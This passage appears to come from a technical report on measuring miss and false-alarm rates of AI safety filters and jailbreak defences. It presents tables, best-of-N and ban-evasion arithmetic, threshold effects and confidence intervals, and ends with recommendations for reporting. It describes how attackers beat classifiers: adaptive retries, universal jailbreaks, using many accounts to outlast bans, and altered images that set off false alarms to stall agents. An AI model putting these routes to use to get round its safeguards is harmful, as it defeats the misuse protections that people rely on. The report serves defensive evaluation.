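| Exchange classifier with probes | No disguise | 0–17% | Company tests, SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra | Measured on whole systems |
| Exchange classifier with probes | Generic rewriting | 1–20% | Replayed jailbreaks, attacks rewritten as stories | Measured on parts of such systems |
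| Exchange classifier with probes | Adaptive attacker | 5% to nearly 100% | Automated attacks, expert testers | Partly measured |

Exact matching catches almost all undisguised copies of items on its list, but nothing else. A filter that tolerates small differences does better, as *GuardrailAgent*'s 16 percent suggests, but it still needs a known original to compare against.

The five guard models compared earlier missed between 7 and 48 percent of harmful responses, with a median of 34 percent. Someone who installs an unfamiliar guard should assume that it misses about a third of undisguised harmful answers until they have tested it at the threshold they intend to use. The threshold can matter more than the choice of guard. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a prompt classifier on 60 examples of an attack called DrAttack. The classifier caught none of them at its default threshold of 0.25 and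 all 60 at 0.03.

Under adaptive attacks, the expected error rate depends mostly on the attacker. The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested let 3 percent of requests through under one attack and 19 percent under another, although the second attack was much weaker against an unguarded model. Attackers can choose their method, so the range of error rates to expect from trained classifiers starts near 20 percent instead of 3.

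*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a milder result. A language model rephrased 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times each and received the classifier's score after every try. Only one prompt got past the classifier, and a second language model recognised that one as harmful. But the researchers did not try several stronger kinds of adaptive attack, so this result doesn't justify a lower estimate.

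The estimates for exchange classifiers with probes rely heavily on companies' own tests. The filter on Claude Fable 5.1 uses this design, and Anthropic reports that it gets the maximum score on a test of undisguised cyberattack requests. The 17 percent at the other end of the range comes from requests that GPT-6 Astra should have refused but answered in some form, and many of those answers may have been low-risk.

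One of Anthropic's outside partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when they used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. SC Media reports that automated attacks, which could go back and try again after each block, succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent against Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. The top of the range reflects the results of the British testers, who had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined by the end of 2025.

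Several of these figures include the model's own refusals, which can change a lot between releases. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent. If a filter missed 10 percent of each model's answers, 4.1 percent of requests would succeed with Sol and 0.85 percent with Astra.

### Expected false positive rates

Honest users have no reason to disguise anything, so different cases matter for false positives. The next table covers ordinary traffic, harmless content that resembles forbidden content, and deliberate attempts to set off false alarms.

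| Filter | Case | Estimate | Main evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Ordinary traffic | 0.001–0.1% | LinkedIn's scans, Copilot's recitation study | Measured |
| Exact match | Resembles forbidden content | Up to 45% | Audit of Content ID | Measured on videos |
| Exact match | Deliberate false alarms | All copies of a wrongly listed item | False ownership claims | Inferred |
| Trained classifier | Ordinary traffic | 0.05–1.5% | Flag rates, Llama Guard on ordinary requests | Measured |
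| Trained classifier | Resembles forbidden content | 2–40% | XSTest, OR-Bench and similar sets | Measured |
| Trained classifier | Deliberate false alarms | Up to 99% | Altered images | Measured on images only |
| Exchange classifier with probes | Ordinary traffic | 0.04–0.3% | Anthropic's flag rates | Mostly measured |
| Exchange classifier with probes | Resembles forbidden content | 2–99% | Medical questions put to Fable 5 | Upper end measured |
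| Exchange classifier with probes | Deliberate false alarms | Unknown | None | – |

The 99 percent for exchange classifiers comes from questions about rare diseases, asked when Anthropic was deliberately blocking almost all biology. The 2 percent is an estimate. Fable 5 had refused 12.4 percent of the specialist exam questions, and the estimate assumes that the later cut of about 85 percent in biology fallbacks applied equally to them. Nobody has repeated the medical tests on the new classifier, so the true figure could be well above 2 percent.

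Attackers can cause false positives as well as misses. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) made small changes to harmless images, altering each colour value by at most 8 or 16 steps out of 255. Llama Guard 3 Vision had flagged none of the originals, but it flagged 77 to 99 percent of the altered versions, depending on the image set, the size of the change and the wording of the prompt. Someone could stop an AI agent from working by placing such images on a web page it has to read. It is an open question whether harmless text could set off an exchange classifier as reliably.

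Unusual formatting may increase false positives even when nobody intends it to. After BigCloneBench was rewritten, two of the clone detectors flagged nearly 99 percent of the non-clones. A safety classifier that has learned to associate odd encodings with attacks could similarly flag a programmer's harmless encoded file.

### From attempts to attackers

The best probe in the study by Cunningham and colleagues let through about 1.4 percent of recorded attacks. An attacker who made 50 independent tries, each with a 1.4 percent chance of success, would have about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰). *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that this formula may not fit adaptive attacks or requests that differ in difficulty.

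The answer can change greatly when some requests are harder than others. In each row of the next table, the average chance of success on a single try is 1.4 percent, and the attacker makes 50 tries at one randomly chosen request.

| How the chance varies between requests | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1.4% chance per try | 51% |
| One request in ten has a 14% chance, the others none | 10% |
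| 1.4% of requests always succeed, the others never | 1.4% |

An attacker who picked a new request at random for each try would have a 51 percent chance in all three cases. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes the variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The 51 percent is probably too high for someone who needs one particular answer, but it is more realistic for someone who would accept any of many answers.

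Tries also depend on one another. Attackers learn from failures, so later tries may be more likely to succeed, and once they find a universal jailbreak, nearly every later try succeeds. But small variations of a failed prompt raise the chance of success much less than the formula implies.

Bans reduce an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. If each try succeeds with probability p and each failed try leads to a ban with probability b, an attacker who keeps trying has a p / (p + (1 − p)b) chance of succeeding before being banned. With p at 1.4 percent and b at 10 percent, that is about 12 percent. But an attacker with ten unconnected accounts would have a 73 percent chance of succeeding with at least one.

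Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by recording many tries at each request. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses a formula for the chance that k tries include a success, based on n recorded tries of which c succeeded:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of 100 recorded tries succeeded, about 25 percent of the possible selections of 50 tries contain neither success, so the estimate is 75 percent. Putting the observed 2 percent into the simpler formula gives 64 percent, and that formula's estimates are too low on average. Researchers then average the results over all requests, so each request counts equally, whether easy or hard.

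One can count attackers instead of tries with a Kaplan–Meier curve, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive when some leave a study early. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses one to estimate how many harmful scenarios remain unbroken after a given number of attack strategies. The same method could estimate how many testers have yet to succeed after a given number of hours. Suppose 20 testers start, eight give up before hour 30, and one of the remaining 12 succeeds at hour 30. The estimated chance of success by then is one in 12, or 8 percent, because nobody knows whether the eight who gave up would have succeeded. Dividing one success by all 20 testers would give 5 percent.

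The estimate will be too high if the people who gave up were the least skilled, but it includes the hours spent on failed attempts, which a list of times to success leaves out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a simulation that could use such a curve. The simulation combines how long would-be attackers keep trying with their chance of succeeding in that time, before and after the company adds its safeguards.

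### Intervals for rare failures

Testers usually find very few serious flaws in a good filter, so the measured rates are uncertain. The next table adds 95 percent intervals for the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. The intervals assume that discoveries happen independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process).

| System | Flaws found | Queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
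|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The upper limit of the final system's interval is more than 200 times the lower limit. That upper limit is the rate at which testers would have found one flaw or none only 2.5 percent of the time, which corresponds to an average of about 5.6 flaws.

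The intervals for the oldest and newest systems overlap. That doesn't rule out a real difference, but the test is too small to establish one, as explained in the section on trained classifiers.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. One tester may send thousands of variations on a single idea, which provide much less information than thousands of separate ideas. *Cortex* (2026), a report on coding agents, warns that correlated attempts and unequal cases make such intervals less reliable, and it calculates a second interval by resampling whole cases instead of single attempts. For a test like Anthropic's, the natural unit to resample would be the tester.

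The number of queries also depends on which users are counted. Cunningham and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused, to leave out people who were using the free access for something else. This rule could also leave out a skilled tester whose attacks the filter rarely detected.

If testers find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. With a failure rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper limit of about 3/n. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts over 1,000 hours in Anthropic's public bounty programme for Fable 5 produced two task-specific jailbreaks but no universal one. The rate of universal jailbreaks could therefore have been as high as 0.03 per 1,000 attempts, or one every 333 hours. That limit is close to the one for the final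 system in the table, in which testers did find a serious flaw.

The same rule applies to false positives. At its lower threshold, the *Reflex-Guard* classifier flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts, so its false positive rate could be as high as 0.15 percent. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 15,000 of 10 million harmless requests. To show that the rate is below 0.05 percent, a developer would need to test about 6,000 harmless requests and get no flags. To show that a miss rate is below 1 percent, a developer would need to test about 300 forbidden outputs and catch them all.

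When a test has a few failures, the usual "plus or minus" calculation can give nonsense. For the one prompt in 30 that got past the classifier in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, it gives a range from −3 to 10 percent. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the Wilson interval instead, because it remains valid near 0 and 100 percent:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

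Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For one failure in 30, the interval is 0.6 to 17 percent.

Many published tests are too small to detect the differences that matter between good filters. *GuidedBench* (2025) found that with 200 test cases, the 95 percent interval for an attack's success rate was about six percentage points wide on average. That is narrow enough to compare attacks whose success rates differ by ten points or more, as the test was meant to do, but too wide to tell a filter that misses 1 percent from one that misses 3 percent.

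### What a developer should report

Outsiders can check a published error rate only if they know what the developer counted. A useful report would contain at least the following:

1. The written policy, including how the developer counts borderline cases. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and deliberately blocks many in the "low-risk dual use" category. Counting those blocks as errors would give a much higher false positive rate than counting only blocks of benign requests.
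2. The threshold, and whether the developer chose it before seeing the test results. *Reflex-Guard*'s perfect score at 0.03 needs confirmation on new data.
3. Results for the same requests with the filter on and off, so that readers can separate the filter's catches from the model's refusals.
4. The number of tries and successes for each request. Suppose nine of 900 tries succeed on one request and five of ten on another. The pooled success rate is 1.5 percent, while the average of the two requests' rates is 25.5 percent.
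5. How the developer selected the test items. Zhang, Guan and colleagues describe a study in which a guard's false positive rate was at most 0.4 percent because the researchers had first removed the harmless images that it flagged. They consider this reasonable in a study of attacks, but the figure says nothing about the guard's ordinary error rate.
6. All the effort that went into attacks, including failed attempts, along with what the testers knew and which tools they used.
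7. False positive rates for separate fields, such as biology and programming, and for whole sessions as well as single requests.
8. The exact model, filters and date of the test. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that a safeguard's strength belongs to a particular combination of safeguards, attacker and model. The test should also cover the finished product, including the software around the filter.

The fifth item is easy to get wrong. For one test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic used its monitoring probes to help sample real requests about finding software vulnerabilities, and a language model then graded them. Using real traffic is a strength, but if the probes miss the same kinds of requests as the filter, the sample will contain too few of those requests. Adding a random sample of traffic that the probes had not selected would reveal some of them, though harmful requests are so rare that this sample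 would have to be very large.

Anyone can check a false positive rate by sending harmless questions, as Okonkwo and colleagues did with medical exams. Checking a miss rate requires forbidden prompts, a way to judge the answers, and permission to attack the system. Developers can't safely publish all of that material, but they could give it to a body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, which could repeat the test and add attacks the developers have never seen.
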